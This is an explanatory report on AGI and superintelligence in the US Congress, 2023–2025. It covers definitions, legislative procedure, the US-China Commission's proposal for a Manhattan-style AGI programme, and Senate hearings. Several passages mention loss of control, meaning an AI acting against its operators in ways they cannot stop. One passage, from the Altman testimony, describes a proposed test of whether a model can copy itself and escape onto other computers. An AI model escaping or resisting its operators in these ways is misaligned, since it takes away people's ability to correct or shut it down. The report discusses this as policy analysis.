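# AGI and superintelligence in the US Congress: hearings, bills and reports, 2023 to 2025

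## How Congress takes up AGI: hearings, bills and advisory reports

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence is AI well beyond the best human abilities. Until recently, both were discussed mainly by researchers and the companies that hoped to build such systems. Between 2023 and 2025, they came up in congressional hearings and bills, in the work of an advisory commission, and finally in a statute.

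The years 2023 to 2025 span two Congresses. The 118th ran from January 3, 2023 to January 3, 2025. Republicans held the House, Democrats held the Senate, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president. The 119th began that day and ends on January 3, 2027. Republicans control both chambers, and Donald Trump, also a Republican, returned to the presidency on January 20, 2025. Republicans also took over as chairs of the Senate's committees, and chairs decide what their committees discuss.

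Members of Congress and their advisers take four main views of AGI. Some treat it as a goal that the United States should reach before China does. Others see it as a danger and want the government to test for it and contain it. A third group considers it an open question that Congress should define and study before acting. Many give it a lower priority than current issues such as jobs, the safety of children who use chatbots, and the sale of advanced chips to China. A member can hold several of these views at once. For example, a senator may want American companies to reach AGI first, fear what an untested system would do, and still spend most of their working time on chatbots and child safety.

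### What the terms mean

There is no generally agreed definition of AGI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists several other definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels in 2023, from "Emerging" (on a par with an unskilled person) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person). Two other definitions use financial or economic thresholds instead of ability, either $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

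Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. METR notes that ChatGPT already counted as "Emerging AGI" on DeepMind's scale. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and splits cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% in total. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a similar dispute in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. Critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

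Superintelligence has no settled definition either. METR uses the word for AI that is more capable than every skilled human at intellectual tasks. On the web forum LessWrong, a participant in *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?* distinguished AI smarter than any one person from AI smarter than humanity as a whole, and doubted that the first kind was intrinsically very threatening. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, uses a lower threshold than any of these, close to what others call AGI.

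A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop, though definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios with no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If an operator could not shut a model down for a day, and then could, this would arguably meet the European definition but not that of Bengio and colleagues. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offer a common definition clear enough to act on. Bengio and colleagues report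 that experts also disagree about the risk itself. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

A law that bans something, or requires a licence for it, has to define its terms clearly enough for a company to work out whether the rule applies to its product. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the difficulty of writing a definition that is broad enough to keep applying as AI changes and narrow enough to make clear whom it binds. Definitions also go out of date quickly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, put forward a definition of an AI system in 2019 and updated it in March 2024, partly because systems that generate text and images had appeared.

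Legislators can avoid having to define intelligence by using a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, such as 10^26 operations. Developers can count these operations, but computation is only a proxy for ability. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, so a threshold for training alone could miss a capable model.

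Congress has also used the term AGI without defining it. The term appears four times in section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which sets up a committee of Pentagon officials to plan for advanced AI. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. The omission does little harm in a planning committee, whose members can settle on a meaning as they work. A licensing rule with the same omission would be hard to enforce, because any developer facing a penalty could pick a definition that its model fails to meet.

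### How a hearing works

A hearing is a session, usually public, at which a committee takes testimony from witnesses and questions them. The chair, who always comes from the majority party, has the main say over which subjects the committee takes up. Witnesses can testify only by invitation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committee staff look for suitable people and often interview them beforehand. Committees generally seek a range of views, but they may invite witnesses who all share one. Senators in the minority can formally demand at least one day with their own witnesses, but they seldom do because the two parties usually agree on a list. The majority normally chooses most of the witnesses on it.

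The committee also decides the order of speakers. It may schedule a witness to speak later so that they can respond to an earlier one. It may also invite a celebrity, such as an actor or the head of a famous AI company, to attract the press.

Witnesses normally submit written testimony in advance and summarise it aloud before members take turns asking questions. House rules guarantee each committee member five minutes to question each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings*. Senate committees set their own limits, often about the same length. Five minutes allows a few exchanges, and a long answer can use up most of it, so a member who wants to ask about both superintelligence and a local factory may have time for only one.

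### From a bill to a law

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, and doing so takes little effort. The sponsor may first circulate the text to colleagues to find cosponsors, whose names show some support. In the House, the sponsor then files the bill electronically or puts it in a wooden box in the chamber. The bill receives a number, starting with "H.R." in the House or "S." in the Senate, and goes to the committee responsible for its subject.

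Most bills never get past committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair picks the few that will get attention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). A hearing is optional, but a bill normally needs a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to pass.

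A bill that clears committee still needs floor time. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control the schedule. They can bring up a bill under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote, or they can ask the Rules Committee to write special terms that let it pass by a simple majority. The Senate has no equivalent procedures, and any senator can object to taking up a bill quickly. To end debate and force a final vote, supporters file a motion for cloture, which usually needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. If the motion passes, the Senate can consider the bill for up to 30 more hours before a final vote, which requires a simple majority.

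Neither party has had 60 Senate seats in these years. Democrats and the independents aligned with them held 51 in the 118th Congress, and Republicans began the 119th with 53. A contested AI bill therefore needs votes from both parties, unless it is part of a budget bill that can pass under special rules.

Both chambers must then approve identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that has not completed this process when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsor must introduce a new one. Every unfinished AI bill of the 118th Congress expired in January 2025.

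Few AI bills of any kind become law. According to the Congressional Research Service, members had introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since the 115th Congress began in 2017, and fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were AI provisions in spending bills or the annual defence bill.

### Why the defence bill carries so much

The defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), sets policy for the Pentagon and authorises its programmes, but separate appropriations provide the money. Because the NDAA reliably passes, members try to attach proposals that would never get their own floor time, including ones that belong to other committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counts 64 consecutive fiscal years with a defence authorisation, up to the act for 2025, which ran to 794 pages.

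On July 31, 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. The bill, which went to the Armed Services Committee, would have required the Pentagon to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by April 1, 2026. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that in December House and Senate negotiators released a compromise defence bill that included a similar committee, now with "Artificial Intelligence Futures" in its name. The committee provision became law on December 18 as section 1535, with the same April deadline.

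The bill's passage also depends on bargaining that leaves little public record. The Senate Armed Services Committee generally marks up its version behind closed doors, and House and Senate negotiators can drop provisions that either chamber has approved. The armed services committees also attach reports to their bills with instructions for Pentagon officials, who generally treat them as orders although they are not legally binding.

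### Commissions and other advisers

Congress sometimes assigns a hard subject to a commission of outside experts or former officials. A commission can study a problem for longer than a committee can, and its members may draw attention that a subcommittee would not. It has no power to carry out its own proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) states that a commission's recommendations are only advisory and that legislators may ignore those they dislike.

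The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is the most important commission for AGI. It is a bipartisan body appointed by the leaders of the two parties in Congress, and in 2024 it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Members of Congress have also written reports, which are advisory like a commission's but are signed by people who can vote on legislation. A bipartisan group of senators issued a policy roadmap in May 2024, after nine forums with outside experts, and a bipartisan House task force of 24 members published 89 recommendations on AI that December.

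### What each document is evidence of

These documents are not equally strong evidence of what members of Congress believe. A witness's warning shows what Congress was told. It is also some evidence about the chair or the minority who invited the witness, but it doesn't establish whether anyone in the room agreed. A member's question is better evidence, since the member used part of a short turn to ask it. But it shows only that the member was interested, because members ask questions to test a claim or embarrass a witness as well as to express a belief.

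An introduced bill shows what its sponsor wants, in wording precise enough to examine, and any cosponsors add their support. Because bills are so easy to introduce, one with a single cosponsor and no markup shows only what two members want. A commission's recommendation, even in an official report, is no stronger evidence of what Congress thinks, because it can be issued without any member's endorsement.

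Only a vote or a statute shows what Congress decided, but a vote for a large bill is weak evidence of support for any one provision in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists section 1535, the AGI provision, alongside rules on secure phones for senior officials, a ban on Pentagon use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a policy on commercial spyware. A member who voted for the act accepted the AGI provision with the rest, and may never have read it.

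The absence of the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" is harder to interpret. Neither appears in any title in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a selected list of the service's AI publications as of November 2026. The list includes titles on chatbot companions, data centres and facial recognition, which fits the view that Congress has more immediate concerns. But it also includes *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which a search of the titles for either term would miss.

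## AGI as a goal: the 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project

On November 19, 2024, the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Manhattan Project was the American effort during the Second World War that produced the first atomic bombs. The commission's annual report made 32 recommendations, marked ten as the most important, and listed this one first. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

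### What the commission asked for

The U.S.-China Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) describes the programme in one paragraph and two bullet points. In one bullet point, the commission recommends that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre to fill a government order risks losing its customer at the next budget. A multiyear contract commits the government for longer, and the company can rely on that commitment when it borrows and builds. The recommendation does not specify a sum or an agency to run the programme.

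The other bullet point asks Congress to direct the secretary of defence to give a "DX" rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". This rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of federal rules on which orders a supplier must fill first, based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Ordinary commercial orders have no rating. Most military orders carry a lower rating, DO, and a supplier must generally accept them and deliver on time even if commercial customers have to wait. DX orders go ahead of both. If a carmaker, a radar programme with a DO rating and an AGI programme with a DX rating all ordered chips from the same American factory, and the factory could not meet every delivery date, it would have to supply the AGI programme first.

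The DX rating moves some buyers up the queue but provides no money and creates no extra chips, although Burgan, a reporter for the technology news site MeriTalk, described it as a way to give AI programmes top funding and resources. It works best when few programmes hold it, because all DX orders rank equally. If the Pentagon gave the rating to chips, servers and power equipment across a whole industry, AI companies would compete for priority among themselves and with the few weapons programmes that already had it. The rules also bind suppliers in the United States, whereas factories in Taiwan made most of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024.

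The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added in the same sentence that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equalled a capable person in every domain would meet the first standard but not the second, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. The difference would matter to an official deciding whether a contractor had delivered AGI.

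Little of the report concerns AGI. Only one of its ten chapters deals with emerging technologies, and that chapter also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. AGI does not appear in the chapter's key findings on AI, which cover chips, computing power, models and data. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who criticised the proposal on the day it came out, found only a handful of mentions of AGI in 793 pages, all in the passages recommending the programme.

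### Why the commissioners wanted to be first

The idea came from Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, who has described proposing it to the other members. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Kuiken, at a hearing to release the report, called it critical to be the first mover on AGI. He said the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got there first.

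Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that historically, countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024). Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI tools to the Pentagon and could gain from a large programme of AI contracts. This potential conflict of interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it carefully.

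The report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (U.S.-China Commission, 2024), makes a similar claim about technology in general. It argues that whichever country secures a lead will shift the balance of power and gain economic benefits far into the century, especially where a technology favours the first to master it.

The case for racing depends on a lead in AGI lasting, but most technological leads shrink because rivals copy, steal or reinvent what the leader has made. The commissioners did not explain in their remarks why a lead in AGI would last. People who expect it to last usually argue that AI research is itself intellectual work, so a system that matched the best people at every task could do it, in as many copies as the available computers could run. They expect the country that had such a system to build the next one faster than its rivals could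 build their first, so that a lead of a few months would grow. They also argue that if the same systems designed weapons or broke into computer networks, the leader might be able to stop its rivals from catching up at all.

The argument is also that racing unnecessarily would be a less serious mistake than waiting too long. If the United States races and AGI turns out to be decades away, the government will have paid too much for data centres that have other uses. If it waits and AGI is close, a rival may gain an advantage that no later spending can undo. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely in the near term could still accept this reasoning and treat the spending as insurance.

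However, this comparison leaves out the possibility that AGI would be dangerous whoever built it. In February 2025, the news outlet Axios asked Kuiken and Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair, about this concern. Kuiken replied that most people would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and accepted that there would be risks along the way. Asked whether a race called for stronger regulation, Schriver said he was not worried at that point. He expected the Trump administration to accept some rules as the technology developed, and was more concerned about American complacency while China "surged ahead".

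Kuiken's answer covers who should have AGI but not loss of control, in which no government would be in charge of the system. Neither measure in the recommendation requires developers to test a system or show that they can contain it. One warning about loss of control came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which grew out of the original Manhattan Project. Edmon Begoli, founding director of an AI security research centre there, had warned in The Washington Times earlier in 2024 about systems so good at their task that they hurt people because their aims are slightly wrong.

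The commissioners left most of the design to others. Kuiken told Axios that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Reuters also noted that the report gave no specific investment strategy. ThePrint, an Indian news site, ran a version of the Reuters story that also described energy infrastructure as a significant bottleneck for training AI. Neither recommended measure deals directly with power supply, although a DX rating could give priority to a data centre's order for electrical transformers.

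### The evidence that China is racing

"China is racing towards AGI," Helberg told Martina and Tong. The commission's report offers much less support for this than for the broader claim that China wants to lead in AI.

The U.S.-China Commission based its technology chapter on a February 2024 hearing on emerging technologies, consultations with experts, and open sources. The chapter describes a long line of state programmes, including Project 596, which gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, and national research programmes begun in 1986 and 1997. In 2015 the government launched "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan with market-share targets for products such as electric cars and phone chips. The Commission argues that under President Xi Jinping the state has tightened its control over research and put more money into AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. This record shows that Chinese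 leaders can organise large technical projects and that they care about AI, but not that they have chosen AGI as a target.

The chapter's findings on the competition are also less alarming than the recommendation. The chapter described China as "having mixed success" in AI. It found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power and, together with its allies, had the advantage in advanced chips. These findings could support a case for protecting an existing lead, but they do not indicate that China was about to reach AGI first.

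Lovely asked why, if solid evidence existed for Helberg's claim, it was missing from such a long report. The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan set the goals of leading the world in AI and having an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030. Lovely estimated that this figure was only slightly higher than market forecasters already expected for China, and so looked like ordinary industrial growth. Lovely also listed technical mistakes in the report, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a sentence that calls the company OpenAI "a closed model". Helberg had not answered a request for comment when the article appeared.

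A reader who welcomed the criticism found two faults with it. First, a public plan from 2017 reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed most people's expectations of AI. Second, commissioners who confuse a product with a model can still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely replied that if a commission looked for evidence that China was racing to build AGI and found none, that was fairly good evidence that it wasn't. This reply would be stronger if the report showed that the commissioners had looked for evidence about AGI in particular, but the hearing behind the chapter covered emerging technologies as a whole.

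The closest the commission came to an answer was in Kuiken's interview with Axios, although he was responding to a question about DeepSeek. The Chinese company had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, in January 2025. Kuiken recalled telling the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

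On this view, the proposal does not depend on proof that China is racing, because proof would come too late. DeepSeek's R1 gives the argument some support, since it surprised many people. But the same reasoning would justify a crash programme for any powerful technology that a rival might be developing in secret. The reasoning also leaves out the effect on China. The reader who answered Lovely doubted that China was racing yet and feared that an American race might lead it to start.

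A later paper by one of the USCC's own policy analysts gave an account of China that is hard to reconcile with Helberg's. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI and distinguished it from what Chinese documents call "general AI". Translators often render the Chinese term as "artificial general intelligence", but in official use, Luong explained, it means AI with broad abilities, which the government wants to adapt to particular industries and use to raise productivity. The term does not imply that the system equals a human mind. American readers of a translated plan can therefore find "AGI" where the Chinese text refers to widely useful software for factories and hospitals.

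According to Luong, China is betting on the adoption of AI throughout its economy, while the leading American companies are betting on very large models. Chinese companies release most of their models openly and charge little for them. Factories, robots and laboratories that use these models then produce data that improves the models. In August 2025 the Chinese government organised its AI policy around widespread adoption and set targets for industry, science and public services.

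Outside experts have described Chinese policy in similar terms. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee on competition with China that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI as a powerful tool across the economy, not to reach AGI. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, also describes China as competing mainly on deployment in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, partly because China recognises its constraints. Members of Congress often hear instead about the 2030 target, which Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, called a fixture of practically every congressional briefing on China's AI.

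None of this rules out a Chinese AGI. Luong left open whether China prefers its strategy or has adapted to American limits on chip sales. A government that could not get enough chips to race might talk about adoption even if it wanted to race. In the paper's comparison for 2025, the largest Chinese training run, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, while the largest American one, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10^26, or about 33 times as many. Chinese companies still stayed close to the frontier. In January 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one combined index of model ability, at a quarter of the price. A company could pursue AGI even if its government had not made it a national goal, and the government could take an interest once the company got close.

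The evidence supports a weaker claim than Helberg's. China wants to lead in AI and has companies near the frontier, and it could turn towards AGI if its leaders came to see it as decisive. That may justify close attention from intelligence agencies and limits on chip exports, but it is a weak basis for telling Congress that a race to AGI is already under way.

### How well the comparison fits

The Manhattan Project was secret. The army hid the project's costs in the military budget, and during the war only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. The AI programme was proposed in a commission's public report, and Congress would have to debate and fund it, so it could not begin in secret. The government could still classify the work, but keeping it secret would be difficult because the leading AI companies sell their models to the public, and their researchers change jobs and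 follow one another's methods. Secrecy did not fully protect the original project either. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

That test is also a problem for the first-mover argument. The United States built the first nuclear weapon and was the only country to have any for four years. China followed in 1964 with Project 596, one of the commission's examples of a successful national programme. If AGI followed the same pattern, being first would bring a few years of advantage and then a standoff between armed rivals. Kuiken's "perpetual" disadvantage is plausible only if, unlike with the bomb, the leader's advantage keeps growing.

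Kuiken defended the comparison by telling Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme "were all contracts with industry". This is largely right. For example, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, in return for its costs and a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the reactors, the plutonium and the bombs, and DuPont had no product to sell to anyone else.

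AI companies own their models and guard them as trade secrets, and their investors expect to profit from them. The recommendation does not specify whether the government would own the AGI it paid for, buy access to it, or simply pay for data centres and leave the model with the company. Kuiken spoke of the American government having the capability, which suggests more than buying access. The government could also own part of the companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) examines that idea mainly as a way to share the wealth that AI produces rather than to control a strategic technology.

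AI has private funding that the atomic bomb lacked, since no company would have built a bomb on its own account in 1942. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion, although another estimate put spending in China as a whole as high as $98 billion. With private spending on this scale, a federal programme could make more difference by obtaining scarce chips and power or by protecting models from theft than by adding money. The DX rating would help obtain chips and power, but nothing in the recommendation would protect models from theft.

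The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on the end product. The scientists of 1942 knew what they were trying to make, and the July 1945 test in New Mexico proved they had made it. There is no such test for AGI. Under the commission's definition, an AI that beat every expert at mathematics but failed at some everyday task would not count, however much power it gave its owner. Officials who held to that definition might keep funding a race long after the strategically important system had been built.

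Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed with the commission that American leadership in AGI is vital but considered the Manhattan Project too narrow a model. They preferred the Apollo programme, which they described as a whole-of-society effort. Apollo was public, so it suits an industry that already works largely in the open. But everyone could see whether an astronaut had walked on the Moon and come home, whereas AGI has no end product that is as easy to recognise.

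The Manhattan Project at least seemed to have a rival. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe had good reason to fear a German bomb. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near a weapon, but the American project continued. Lovely drew a similar lesson from the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. New intelligence showed that it had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. In both cases Americans had a real adversary but badly overestimated its progress. Once a crash programme has contracts, staff and political backers, it may also be hard to stop when better information arrives.

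### What became of the proposal

The proposal was hard to turn into a bill. A sponsor would have had to choose a budget and an agency, decide who would own the result, and define AGI precisely enough for a contractor to know when the job was done. The DX rating needed no new law, since the secretary of defence can already assign it.

According to Axios, the commissioners were still circulating the report among legislators and administration officials in February 2025. Congress was mostly occupied with a large budget bill, but Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up because outcompeting China had broad support in both parties.

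The AGI provision that became law that December, section 1535 of the defence act, set up a planning committee, not a programme to build AGI. Its use of the same term as the commission is not evidence that its supporters took their idea from the commission. The comparison with the bomb stayed in use on Capitol Hill. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, called for Manhattan Project urgency in a 2025 exchange with Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic.

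The commission's top recommendation changed in its 2025 report to a single federal body for economic statecraft, as The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported. The commission again asked for a large national technology effort, but this one centered on quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quoted a passage that still promised lasting advantages to whoever leads, with artificial intelligence added in brackets after quantum. Other proposals dealt with AI in physical form. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, lists tighter export controls on advanced autonomous machines and an investigation into whether China sells robots at unfairly low prices.

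In March 2026 Luong's staff paper described China's approach as a fundamentally different theory of how a country comes to lead in AI. In June the U.S.-China Commission published a glossary of AI terms for Congress and the public. The announcement, *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026), quoted Schriver on what competition with China over AI means for American security and the economy. The "stack" is everything AI depends on, from chips and data centres to models and the products built on them.

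A chapter of the U.S.-China Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, also covers the stack, examining China's attempt to control AI "from wafer to weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarised the report's 30 recommendations and mentioned no AGI programme. The summary may have left things out, but it would probably have included a renewed call for a national race to AGI. The AI proposals it described concern Chinese products and American chips. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorisation before use in areas such as critical infrastructure.

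Under a newer proposal, companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed for its own AI. Like the DX rating proposed in 2024, this requirement would put American AI projects ahead of other buyers when chips are scarce, but it does not name AGI as the purpose.

By the time of the 2026 report, Schriver was the commission's chair and Kuiken, who had first proposed the AGI project, was its vice chair, so a change of leadership does not explain the shift.

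## AGI as a danger: Senate testimony in 2023 and 2024

By November 2024, when the commissioners called for a race to AGI and said little about losing control of it, a Senate subcommittee had been hearing about that danger for 18 months. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its senior minority member. At three hearings in 2023 and 2024, they questioned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, several academics, and former employees of AI companies, all under oath.

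Witnesses who feared AGI warned that people could use a capable model to do great harm, for example by making a biological weapon, and that its operators could lose control of it. Witnesses disagreed about how soon either might happen, and some were more concerned about harm AI was already doing.

### Altman's proposal for a licensing agency

The first hearing was on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neuroscience known for challenging the AI industry's claims.

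Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), spoke of the "tremendous possibilities" of safe AI. In person he also asked for regulation. He described his plan most fully in an answer to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A new federal agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away. Before release, a model would have to pass specific safety tests, including one of whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would then audit the results.

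Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models the law would cover. Altman replied that a compute threshold would be easiest, although it would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, such as changing a person's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. A developer can estimate compute before training a model but may not know what the model can do until afterward.

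Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not imagine a licensing scheme broad enough for such a varied technology. She also said Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without licensing. Altman agreed that current models did not need a licensing agency. He wanted one for when AI approached AGI, which he said might take a long time. Licensing would therefore have put little or no burden on the products OpenAI was selling in 2023.

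Marcus also wanted an agency, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms before they can sell it. Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and leave the underlying technology alone. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, found this hard to understand. He compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence.

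Other senators liked the idea of an agency but doubted it would work. Hawley argued that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and preferred to let people sue AI companies. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientists. This is a serious problem for Altman's plan, because the agency's staff would have to judge systems more advanced than any they had seen, using tests that mostly did not exist yet.

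Hawley also asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, though he said he did so "spiritually, not literally", and mainly wanted to stop companies from releasing untested products to 100 million people. Altman opposed a fixed-length pause because nobody had decided what would happen when it ended. He preferred standards that a model had to meet, and expected developers to eventually find something they did not understand and have to stop. Blumenthal and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, did not believe anyone would pause.

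### Jobs or the end of humanity

Early in the hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman as calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare", and asked whether Altman shared that concern. Blumenthal had misread the line, which comes from a 2015 blog post in which Altman was writing about human extinction.

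Altman did not correct him. He answered that AI would significantly affect jobs in ways nobody could predict precisely, and that he expected the jobs of the future to be better. He described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs.

Marcus was less confident about jobs. New technologies had always created new work, but he thought AGI would eventually replace a large share of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years. He then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction or superhuman machines, and Blumenthal moved on.

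Altman's fears are easier to infer from the tests he proposed later that morning. One would check whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, which would be unnecessary if the main risk were unemployment.

Hirono was the only senator to use the term AGI, and she agreed with Altman that it could bring major harms. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. Near the end, Blumenthal asked when self-aware AI might arrive, and Marcus replied that nobody understood self-awareness well enough to give a date.

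Most of the 13 senators who attended spent their time on other subjects. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, worried about elections. Her staff had asked ChatGPT to write a post about long lines at a polling place, and it had sent voters to an invented address. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked how musicians would be paid when AI imitated their songs. Ossoff warned Altman to protect children, and Booker asked about the power of a few large companies. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Graham did not want to give AI companies the legal protection that Congress had given social media companies. Hawley began with voter manipulation, and his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) put election integrity and company liability in its headline.

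Marcus said near the end that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought the focus on current risks was appropriate, but also wanted time spent on the risks of more capable systems, which he said were "maybe not super far" away.

### Biological weapons and the problem of control

The subcommittee spent much more time on those risks at its hearing on July 25, 2023. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer at the University of Montreal who later led the *International AI Safety Report*; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Four days earlier, seven leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

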